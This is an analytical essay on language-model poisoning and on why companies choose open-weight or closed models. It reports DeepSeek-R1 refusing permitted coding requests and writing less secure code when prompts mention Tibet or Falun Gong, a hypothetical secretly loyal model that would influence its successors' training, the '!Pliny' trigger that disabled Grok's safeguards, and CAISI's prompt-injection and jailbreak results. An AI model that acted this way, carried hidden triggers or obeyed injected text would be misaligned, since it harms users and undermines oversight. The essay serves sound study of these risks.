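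For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of these responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found broken logic, false facts or misused programming functions in 68.0% of them. The errors are hard to filter out because the text and code look normal. Of the code samples, 93.6% passed the public filters used for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of real files from GitHub. Language models did not reliably find the defects that human reviewers had marked.

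The pass rate needs to be interpreted with some care, because StarCoder2 is trained on code repositories, while Poison Fountain sends its output to crawlers visiting websites. Someone would have to upload the code to a repository before it could reach StarCoder2's training set.

The researchers also searched Common Crawl and found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that ran Poison Fountain or a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless supply of meaningless pages. They found one page in the FineWeb training set, from a tarpit. The search did not measure any effect on a model.

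It is misleading to compare the figure of 564 with the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain's errors vary from one document to the next, so a model has no single behaviour to learn from them. In small numbers, they would probably have about as much effect as other bad writing and broken code on the web. However, the developer released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and a later version could repeat one false claim consistently.

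### Malware on Hugging Face

Malicious files on Hugging Face are well documented, but the examples described earlier, the trending repository HiddenLayer reported and the models JFrog counted, are cases of malware, not data poisoning. The repository's password-stealing script would have worked whatever the model's weights were.

People sometimes use these cases as evidence of poisoning. In a guide, Vectra AI cites HiddenLayer's repository to show that the threat of data poisoning "is no longer theoretical". Vectra AI also says that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens. A criminal could put malware and altered weights in the same download, but finding malware isn't evidence that the weights were altered.

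### An accidental trigger and an unauthorised instruction

The closest thing to a backdoor planted through the public web is a fault Banerjee describes in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it may have been an accident. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) on the social network X. Banerjee says xAI trained Grok 4 on data from X full of these posts, and that typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove its safeguards. He knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this.

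If this account is right, ordinary public posts can create a trigger in a commercial model. But the evidence that the trigger came from training is incomplete. Grok can search X while it answers, and Banerjee doesn't describe a test with search switched off. A name that appears beside thousands of jailbreaks might also work as an ordinary instruction to imitate them.

Two other faults in Grok were deliberate but didn't involve training. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to its instructions.

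Neither change was poisoning, since the weights stayed the same and xAI could fix the problem by restoring the old prompt. Users would have found it hard to tell either change from poisoning. People discovered the February instruction because they could get Grok to reveal its system prompt, but a model can't list what its training taught it to do.

### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

Whether a model is closed or open-weight, its developer can change its instructions, training data and weights, and decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Publishing the weights gives outsiders a fixed copy to examine, though the developer could still have planted a backdoor in it.

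The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran a copy of the full 671-billion-parameter model without DeepSeek's app or service, so any unusual behaviour had to come from the weights or the researchers' prompts.

They gave the model 50 coding tasks and changed one detail in its instructions, which was whom the code was for. One version mentioned a financial institution based in Tibet, for example. This had nothing to do with the task, so it shouldn't have affected the code. With 121 versions of the instructions and five attempts at each task, there were

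$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

prompts. A language model judged whether the code was secure. Its verdict on whether code was vulnerable was correct for 91% of 85 samples that a person had also rated.

With no added detail, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out at 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. R1 gave 250 answers to each version of the instructions, so about 68 programs were vulnerable instead of about 48. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions, so a few would score high by chance. It says mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but doesn't give details of its tests.

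R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. In some of these cases, R1 planned the complete program in its visible reasoning and then answered that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the researchers had added no outside filter that could have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to follow these rules might have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have made its code worse. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave one way on a narrow subject changes its behaviour on others.

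This explanation is reasonable but untested. The small size of the effect doesn't rule out sabotage, since a careful attacker would keep the flaws rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes. The refusals are better evidence against sabotage, because somebody who wanted Falun Gong to use insecure software wouldn't train the model to refuse almost half of the group's requests.

A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on R1's answers had similar biases, often stronger ones. This suggests that distillation passed the biases to a model built on an American company's base model. Someone who avoids Chinese base models could still encounter these biases in a model trained on a Chinese model's answers.

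### Censorship and weak safeguards

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The evaluation found several faults that are easy to mistake for backdoors.

| What CAISI tested | DeepSeek compared with US models | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in its input | About 12 times as likely to follow them, for R1-0528 | Weak resistance to prompt injection |
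| Whether a model answers harmful requests when the user tries a common jailbreak | 94% of requests for R1-0528, against 8% | Weak resistance to misuse |
| Whether a model repeats misleading Chinese government narratives | Four times as many | Political bias or censorship |

None of these tests looks for a backdoor. Anybody could get past R1-0528's weak safeguards with a well-known jailbreak, whereas a backdoor is useful to an attacker because others don't know the trigger. Testers could find the political answers by asking direct questions. These results are good reasons to be careful about using the models as agents or as sources on Chinese politics, but they aren't evidence of hidden sabotage.

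ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* mentions suggestions that Chinese models could be a "backdoor" for China's intelligence services, but describes no such case. Assaf Morag of the security firm Flare tells ITPro that the largest risks are often in areas such as data governance and the supply chain, not necessarily in the weights.

### Secret loyalties

A developer, or someone with similar access, might eventually plant something harder to find than a backdoor. Banerjee describes a model with a secret loyalty, which would advance the goals of one person or government in many situations without needing a trigger. For example, it might give slightly worse advice to that government's rivals, or help put a copy of itself in charge of training the next model.

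Banerjee's argument depends on two assumptions: that a developer can reliably train a lasting disposition into a model, and that nobody else can easily prove the model has it. He finds both plausible but is fairly uncertain. He thinks that if both hold, secret loyalty is the most serious long-term threat to a model's integrity, partly because a loyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

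The two assumptions partly conflict. To know that the training had worked, the developer would need a test that reveals the loyalty, and an inspector might find a similar test. But the developer would know which goal to test for and would have an unaltered copy to compare with, while an inspector might have neither. The loyal model would also have to recognise when it was safe to act, and Banerjee writes that models aren't yet capable enough to do this. He gives no example of a secretly loyal model.

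### Is there a confirmed case?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone secretly poisoning a widely used language model. None of the cases above meets all of those conditions.

| Case | Behaviour in a public model | Caused by training or edited weights | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Some false answers | Not shown, and web search explains much of it | Probably |
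| Chinese state media | More favourable answers in Chinese | Likely | No evidence that models were the target |
| Poison Fountain | None shown | Not shown | Yes, openly |
| Malicious files on Hugging Face | None shown | No, the harm came from program code | Yes, to infect computers |
| "!Pliny" in Grok 4 | Safeguards removed, by one account | Likely | No evidence |
| Changes to Grok's instructions | Slanted or irrelevant answers | No | Yes |
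| Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 | A modest increase | Likely | Unlikely, according to CrowdStrike |
| Refusals by DeepSeek-R1 | Refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong | Yes | Probably, as censorship |

The refusals come closest to meeting the standard. If DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid politically sensitive groups, it deliberately gave the model a behaviour that a programmer abroad might not expect. But the rules behind it are public and the user can see the refusal, so it makes more sense to call this censorship than poisoning, even though the user still doesn't get the code.

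How reassuring the lack of a confirmed case should be depends on how likely somebody would be to find one. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the public record, that someone has secretly poisoned a widely used model. Let $d$ be the probability that, if so, someone would have discovered it and published the proof. After finding no confirmed case, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

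Suppose $p$ is 20%. If investigators would catch and report 90% of such attacks, the absence of a reported case lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If they would catch and report only 10%, the probability falls only to about 18.4%. The 20%, 90% and 10% are invented for illustration, but the comparison shows that the absence of a reported case is weaker evidence when detection is poor.

Some attacks are also more likely to be discovered than others. A popular open-weight model that told everyone the same lie would probably be caught quickly, because anyone could reproduce the answer and security companies would be glad to announce it. A rare trigger in a closed model is much less likely to be found. Banerjee says similarly that the public record of state sabotage of technology may leave out the most successful operations.

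But a backdoor that affects more systems is harder to hide. One that responded to any American codebase would reach a huge number of systems, but Banerjee thinks testers might well notice it before release. One that responded only to the text "var_47" would be easier to hide, but would affect only code containing that text. An attacker who had already broken into a few valuable codebases could add the text there. The lack of a public case is very little evidence against an attack that narrow.

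## How do price and trust decide which models people use?

The number of people a poisoned model could harm depends on how many use it. Companies that build software on language models can usually get an open-weight model for much less than a closed one, but in 2025 most customers on one large marketplace paid for closed models.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied that marketplace, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to more than 500 models through a single interface. Customers can therefore change models without signing a new contract. The researchers combined daily figures on usage and prices from May to September 2025 with scores from public benchmarks.

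### Paying six times as much

Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and took about 96% of the revenue. Their usage-weighted price per token was about six times that of open-weight models. The paper also gives average prices for summer 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight. Both price comparisons cover only the tokens a customer sends to the model.

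Open-weight models are cheap largely because any company with the right hardware can sell access to them. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter and competed on price, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Closed models with more sellers weren't necessarily cheaper, as all five sellers of Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price.

Closed models were slightly better on average. Open models scored 89.6% as high on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. The gap is larger when measured in errors. If a closed model answers 80% of questions correctly and an open one 72%, the open model has 90% of the closed model's score but makes 40% more errors. Open models were also catching up faster. In the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA, and a year later it took 13.

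To see whether price and quality explained what people used, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to the models on OpenRouter in July 2025:

$$\log(\text{tokens}_m) = \beta_P \log(\text{price}_m) + \beta_B\,\text{scores}_m + \beta_O\,\text{open}_m + \varepsilon_m.$$

The coefficient $\beta_O$ measures the difference in usage between open and closed models with the same price and benchmark scores. The estimates ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since $e^{-1.0} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-2.1} \approx 0.12$, open models got between 63% and 88% less use than comparable closed ones. In the versions of the equation that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models, the estimates were still negative but no longer statistically significant.

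For each week, the researchers then checked whether each closed model had an open rival with both a higher benchmark score and a lower price. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA (0.75 against 0.67) and on a test of programming problems (0.52 against 0.46). Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but GPT-4.1 got far more use.

Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57% to 80% if users had replaced closed models with open ones wherever an open one was better and cheaper. The exact figure depends on the benchmark and on how the researchers chose the replacement. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025 and calculated possible savings of $24.8 billion. This figure is very rough. OpenRouter had only about 1% of the market, and the researchers assumed that everyone else buys models the way its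 customers do. They also assumed that the replacement would use as many tokens as the original, although some models write much longer answers than others, and they left out the cost of switching.

### Is the difference trust?

Buyers evidently valued something about closed models that price and benchmark scores didn't capture. Nagle and Yue say their data can't show what it was. Nagle is advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. In a post for the foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle (2025) suggests several possible reasons. Teams may have built their software around the way one model behaves. They may feel safer with an established company, not know about the newest open models, or want a contract that makes somebody liable if things go wrong. Some may be wary of Chinese developers.

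Switching costs alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose changing models costs a company $10,000 in testing and rewritten prompts. If the company uses $V$ million tokens a month and the prices are $p_{\text{closed}}$ and $p_{\text{open}}$, the number of months before the change pays for itself is

$$m = \frac{10{,}000}{V\,(p_{\text{closed}} - p_{\text{open}})}.$$

A company that uses 1 billion tokens a month saves $1,820 a month by switching from GPT-4.1 to Qwen 235B, and breaks even in about five and a half months. By then a newer model may have replaced both. A company that uses 100 billion tokens a month breaks even in less than two days. Two companies that trust both models equally could therefore make opposite choices.

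Some customers who seemed to overpay may also have chosen well. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the heavily used closed models that cost more and scored lower than an open model. Many developers used Claude for large software projects, but the study's programming benchmark consists of short competition problems. A customer who had tried both models on a real project might have had good reason to pay more for Claude.

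The study also can't separate distrust of open-weight models from distrust of Chinese companies. Nagle and Yue name six open models that accounted for much of the better and cheaper competition. Five were Chinese, and the sixth was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In this data, a buyer who avoided Chinese developers but had no objection to open weights would have looked like someone who avoided open models.

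In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle divides companies' concerns about open models into valid ones, such as switching costs, reliability, regulation and security, and misconceptions. One misconception is that using an open model makes a company's private data public. He points out that a company can run the model itself, in which case "Your data's never leaving your servers." But the OpenRouter customers in his study were sending their data to a host, so they had reason to worry about where it went, whether the model was open or closed.

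### What changed in 2026

Open-weight models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter within a year of the study. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, an anonymous compilation of OpenRouter's daily figures for the ten largest developers, shows closed models leading 60–40 in March 2026 and open-weight models leading 60–40 by mid-June. The investor Tunguz reports a later snapshot in which open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. His figure comes from a report by two US House committees.

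Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) puts open-weight models' share of tokens at 11% in April and 29% in June. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) extends the series to 22 August, when the share reached a record 62%. The widely repeated figures of 7% in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026 come from the Financial Times. The Hungarian news site Infostart repeats them from Portfolio, another Hungarian outlet.

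| Service and what it counts | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, all tokens | May to September 2025 | 21% | Nagle and Yue |
| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | March 2026 | about 40% | Anonymous compilation |
| OpenRouter, ten largest developers | Mid-June 2026 | about 60% | Anonymous compilation |
| OpenRouter, American requests | August 2026 | 60% | House report, cited by Uren |
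| Vercel | December 2025 | 7% | Financial Times, via Infostart |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Vercel |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Vercel |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | Financial Times, via Infostart |

If distrust of open-weight models kept people on closed ones in 2025, it was either weaker than it looked or faded quickly. But customers didn't necessarily abandon closed models, since the compilation of OpenRouter's figures shows use of both kinds rising, with use of open-weight models rising much faster. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* says developers are replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. A company might send a million routine support messages to a cheap open model and keep a closed one for the few hundred that matter most, so its token count would be weak evidence of which model it trusts more.

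Spending gives a very different picture. In June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for less than 4% of what customers spent, so closed models still took more than 96% of the money. That is about the same share as on OpenRouter in 2025. The two shares also show the difference in price. If open models have a share $s$ of tokens and a share $e$ of spending, the average closed token costs

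$$\frac{(1-e)/(1-s)}{e/s}$$

times as much as the average open one. For Vercel in June this comes to nearly 10 times or more. The same formula gives 6 for Nagle and Yue's OpenRouter data, which matches their estimate. Part of the difference between the two services may come from the mix of models their customers chose.

Uren cites a much larger figure from the House report, that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. This is the largest gap the committees found between particular models, not an average. It also applies only to models accessed through a service, since the report doesn't estimate the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own computers.

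The growth on Vercel was also concentrated. DeepSeek's models handled 22.6% of all tokens in June, which would be more than three-quarters of the open-weight total. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in production that month. A few heavy users can change a model's share of tokens substantially even if most companies keep using the same models.

New releases can also raise the share temporarily. Tunguz notes that developers test each new model heavily when it comes out, though usage then tends to settle at a higher level than before. Vercel's 62%, a record set on a single day in August, is therefore a poor measure of ordinary use.

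The telecommunications company AT&T is an example of a heavy user. According to Infostart's account of the Financial Times article, AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year. Andy Markus, who is responsible for data and AI there, said the company processes 45 billion tokens a day and that cost is critical at that volume. At Nagle and Yue's average prices for 2025, the difference between using only closed and only open models would be

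$$45{,}000 \times (\$1.86 - \$0.23) \approx \$73{,}000 \text{ a day},$$

or about $27 million a year. AT&T surely pays different prices, and running its own models has costs that this leaves out, but the sum is large enough to pay for a good deal of testing. Markus also said that open models fine-tuned on AT&T's own data do as well as closed ones on the company's tasks, or better.

### What the routers don't see

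OpenRouter and Vercel have data only on the requests that pass through them. That leaves out a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a hospital that runs an open-weight model in its own building. It also leaves out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use. Nagle and Yue excluded fine-tuned models as well, and the ability to fine-tune is a main reason companies want open weights.

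Spending data from routers leaves out self-hosted models, because nobody pays a router to run a downloaded model. The House report warns that the data could therefore "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open-weight models. The data also leaves out direct contracts with closed developers, which would make the share of open-weight models look larger than it is. Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's customers probably favor open models more than most buyers do, because people use the service to switch between models.

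Router data can't settle which effect is larger. Suppose a router handles 1% of the market and 60% of its tokens go to open-weight models. If the open-weight share in the other 99% is $x$, the share in the whole market is

$$0.01 \times 60\% + 0.99\,x.$$

The total is 10.5% if $x$ is 10% and 50.1% if $x$ is 50%, so the router's own 60% hardly affects it. The router's data are useful for showing a trend among customers who switch easily, and for comparing prices.

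Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that, according to the committees, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. Download counts include models that companies run themselves, but they are a poor guide to use.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to ask about the models they use. They added DoorDash in July. The Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen argue that the United States is becoming dependent on Chinese models. They chose companies already known to use those models, so the cases show how some large companies choose models but not how common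 those choices are.

All three companies said they choose models on performance, cost, response time and flexibility. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". An American company that wants a very capable model it can alter has few domestic options. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

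Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer-service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China (2025). The company's emphasis changed after Congress had started asking questions. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports Airbnb as saying that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Both this statement and Chesky's could be true.

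DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the company counted a family once it had cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash therefore spent at least $125,000 running the 25 families, which is little for a company of its size, though the true amount may be much higher. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so neither would appear in the developers' sales figures.

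DoorDash chose a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI for its quality as well as its price. Fortune (2026) quotes DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang as saying that the model was "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". But Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's research lab said both Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5, had beaten the older Anthropic models it relied on and cost less. DoorDash seems to pick a model for each job, and it gave the lower-level work to Kimi.

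DoorDash's answers also show that the time needed to switch models can vary widely within one company. DoorDash could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but it could move most other uses almost at once. If other companies are similar, customers may keep using some models for months after losing confidence in them and drop others almost immediately.

Cursor's customers didn't know which base model they were choosing. In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, a coding model that it said could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* says the company disclosed only later that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the House report, the public found out because an independent developer identified it. Cursor's technical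 report now names Kimi as the starting point. Customers who chose Composer 2 before the base model was known were relying on Cursor's reputation and couldn't decide whether to trust Moonshot.

Cursor may stop using Chinese open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, quotes the committees as saying that Cursor's developer, Anysphere, "plans to explore phasing out" these models because of "geopolitical risk". The company hasn't made a decision or set a timetable. It also has a commercial reason to switch from Kimi to Grok, regardless of any worries about China. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* notes that SpaceX develops the Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train.

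Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that the Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Disclosure would be meant to discourage that use without banning it, but it would work only if customers care where a model comes from.

### Four things a buyer might trust

"Trust" can mean at least four things, and not all of them favour closed models. A buyer may trust a supplier to keep data private, to give good answers, to keep the model available, or to sell a model without hidden behaviour. The table shows what the companies in these accounts mentioned.

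| Trust in | What buyers said | What it seems to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Digital Realty keeps customer data out of outside closed models; Airbnb uses Chinese models only through approved American providers | Open weights on the buyer's own computers or an approved host's |
| Answers | AT&T and DoorDash found open models as good as closed ones or better for some tasks | Whichever model does best in the buyer's tests |
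| Continued supply | DoorDash estimated how long replacement would take; Cursor's "geopolitical risk" may include this | Unclear |
| No hidden behaviour | Nobody gave it as a reason for choosing or rejecting a model | Unclear |

Digital Realty, a data centre operator, built an internal chat tool on open-weight models. Scott Wallace, one of its directors, told the Financial Times that the company never allows customer data into outside closed models, according to Infostart. Privacy concerns led this buyer towards open weights, the reverse of the misconception Nagle describes. The company still uses closed models for some work, depending on how sensitive and difficult the task is.

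Using an open-weight model through a router requires trust in a host as well as a developer. By default, OpenRouter divides requests for a model among the available hosts according to price. A customer who keeps that setting lets the router choose which host receives the data. Nagle and Yue couldn't see how much each host was used, so their study doesn't show whether customers would pay more for a host they knew.

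Companies that worry about losing access to a model could prefer either open-weight or closed models. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt or loses interest, while the customer of a closed model loses it as soon as the developer withdraws it. But if the company wants the next version, it still depends on the developer. According to the House report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Anysphere's "geopolitical risk" could refer to these Chinese restrictions, American restrictions, customers' objections or fear of sabotage.

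Buyers probably talk about quality and price because they can check them. A company can try a model on its own work for a week and see whether the answers are good enough. It learns whether supply is reliable when something goes wrong. But it may never find out whether a host keeps its data private or whether a model has a backdoor. Economists call a product or service a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, because the driver often can't tell whether the old part needed replacing. Buyers of such goods tend to rely on reputation or an outside inspector. A famous developer may therefore be able to charge more for safety than its record justifies, and being careful may earn a little-known developer no credit.

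A choice experiment could put a price on each kind of trust, which usage data can't do. Researchers would show buyers pairs of imaginary models that differ in price, benchmark score, developer's country and host, then record which one they pick. A simple version assumes that a buyer values a model at

$$U = aq - bp + c + h,$$

where $q$ is its score, $p$ its price per million tokens, and $c$ and $h$ are the effects of the country and the host. Dividing $c$ by $b$ gives the value of the developer's country in dollars. Suppose a buyer is equally happy with an American model at $2.00 and a Chinese one with the same score, on the same host, at $0.50. The American label is then worth $1.50 per million tokens to that buyer. Changing only the host would show how much of that premium disappears when an American company runs the Chinese model.

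The answers would still be about hypothetical purchases, and a manager might claim to care more about security than the company's spending suggests. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". DoorDash is a partial counterexample, since it told the committees that it treats its models' outputs as untrusted. But it still uses the 25 families of Chinese models, so heavy use of a model is poor evidence that the buyer trusts it.

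## Does the spread of cheap models give attackers more to attack?

DoorDash's 25 families of Chinese models give an attacker 25 more things to poison, but a count of models is a poor measure of the danger. A poisoned model that only sorts restaurant reviews can do much less harm than one that issues refunds. The expected harm of an attack on one model, meaning the average over all the ways the attack could turn out, is roughly

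$$H = p \times N \times q \times D.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attacker gets a working backdoor into the model, and $N$ is the reach, the number of users exposed if that happens. Each exposed user then has a chance $q$ of meeting the trigger without anyone noticing in time. Those who do suffer average damage $D$, which depends on what the model has permission to do.

The first two factors can offset each other completely. In this illustration, all the numbers are invented.

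| | Derivative of an open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 100% | 0.05% |
| Users | 50,000 | 100 million |
| Users exposed, on average | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Both attacks expose 50,000 people on average, but the attack on the closed model fails 1,999 times out of 2,000 and exposes 100 million people at once when it succeeds. A criminal who wants money this month would choose the derivative, while a government with time and staff might try the closed model.

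Permissions can matter more than either number. Suppose that in both cases 2% of the exposed users encounter the trigger without anyone noticing. If the derivative is a coding agent that can read passwords, each of those users might lose $1,000, and the expected harm is $1 million. If the closed model only answers questions, each might lose $10, and the expected harm is $10,000. The comparison would reverse if the closed model had access to the passwords instead.

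The formula also treats reach and discovery as separate, although a popular model has more people who might notice a fault. Suppose $M$ users would eventually meet the trigger, each has a chance $r$ of recognising the problem and reporting it, and the first report ends the attack. The average number who meet the trigger before it ends is

$$\frac{1-(1-r)^M}{r}.$$

If one user in 1,000 would report the problem, this gives about 390 people when $M$ is 500, about 990 when $M$ is 5,000, and 1,000 when $M$ is a million. Once the user base passes a certain size, extra users add almost nothing to the harm.

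This works only if a report ends the attack, but nobody can recall copies of a derivative that people have already downloaded. If the backdoor produces flaws that look like ordinary mistakes, $r$ may be close to zero, in which case each additional user gives the attacker another target.

### Do low prices add exposure or move it?

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could get in. Cheap models probably enlarge it when they lead people to use models more, but a company that replaces an expensive model with a cheap one may only be changing whom it is exposed to.

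The European bank Revolut, for example, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Those engineers were already using AI to write code, so the switch changed which developers the bank depends on. Whether that makes the bank less safe depends on how likely each developer's models are to be poisoned, which nobody has measured.

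Low prices add exposure when they make new work worth doing. A company won't pay $2 to have a model summarise a support call if the summary is worth $1, but it will pay 20 cents. OpenRouter's figures fit this explanation, since they show the use of open-weight and closed models rising together. They don't prove it, because models also became more capable over the same months, and companies might have found new uses at the old prices.

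Some people become exposed without choosing a new model themselves. Cybernews reports that the German software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones. It also cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. If they do, many of their employees and customers will use a new model without knowing it.

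Using many models gives an attacker more ways in, but how much that matters depends on what the models share. Suppose a company divides its work equally among ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of being poisoned. On average 1% of its work is exposed, exactly as it would be with one model. But the chance that at least one of the ten is poisoned is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

The company should worry about the 9.6% if every model can open the same customer database, but the 1% is a better guide if each model can reach only the data for its own small task.

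DoorDash's automated code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. A backdoor in either model could make the reviewer overlook a security flaw. To benefit, an attacker would need to plant a flaw in the code or wait for a programmer to introduce one by mistake.

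### The developer or anyone at all

Cheap open-weight models reach users in several ways, and some require trusting many more people than others.

| What a company uses | Whom it has to trust not to have altered the weights |
|---|---|
| The original model, downloaded and checked against the developer's signature | The developer |
| The original model on a known host | The developer and the host |
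| A derivative from a known company | The developer and that company |
| A derivative from an unknown publisher | The developer and whoever opened the account |

In every row, somebody outside the developer could also have poisoned the web pages or purchased data that it trained on.

To poison an original model, an attacker would need access to a company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, or to its training data. Attacking through an unknown derivative takes an account on a model repository and, judging by the demonstrations, less than $100 of computing. Most of the growth in open-weight use that OpenRouter and Vercel recorded is in well-known models run through commercial hosts. This growth increases what an attacker could gain by poisoning one of those models at its source, but little can be inferred from it about how many people run copies uploaded by strangers.

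Price probably matters less when people choose a derivative of an open-weight model. The original weights are usually free to download, so a stranger can't offer a lower price. Users can still save on hardware, because a volunteer's compressed copy can run on a home computer that couldn't hold the original.

The political debate mostly leaves out unknown publishers. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release for the November report, the committees worry that Americans must choose between "expensive or proprietary" American models and cheap Chinese ones. An unknown publisher's poisoned derivative of an American open-weight model would fit neither category.

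### What distrust prevents and what it misses

Much of the distrust of Chinese models is about where users' data goes. War on the Rocks points out that the models' developers are subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence work, and that users give these systems proprietary code and business plans. This is a good reason not to send such material to a service in China. It doesn't apply in the same way to a copy of the weights on an American server, which can run without sending its input to the developer.

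Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, which deals with that problem. Fortune (2026) describes downloadable weights as almost "a proactive answer" to "surface-level security concerns". But the weights are the same wherever they run. If Alibaba had trained a model to write insecure code for one company, the model would still do so on American servers.

Hosting can still help against some backdoors. A host that blocks unexpected network connections would stop a backdoor from uploading passwords, but not from inserting a flaw in code, which needs no connection. The protection comes from the network rules, which a host in any country could apply.

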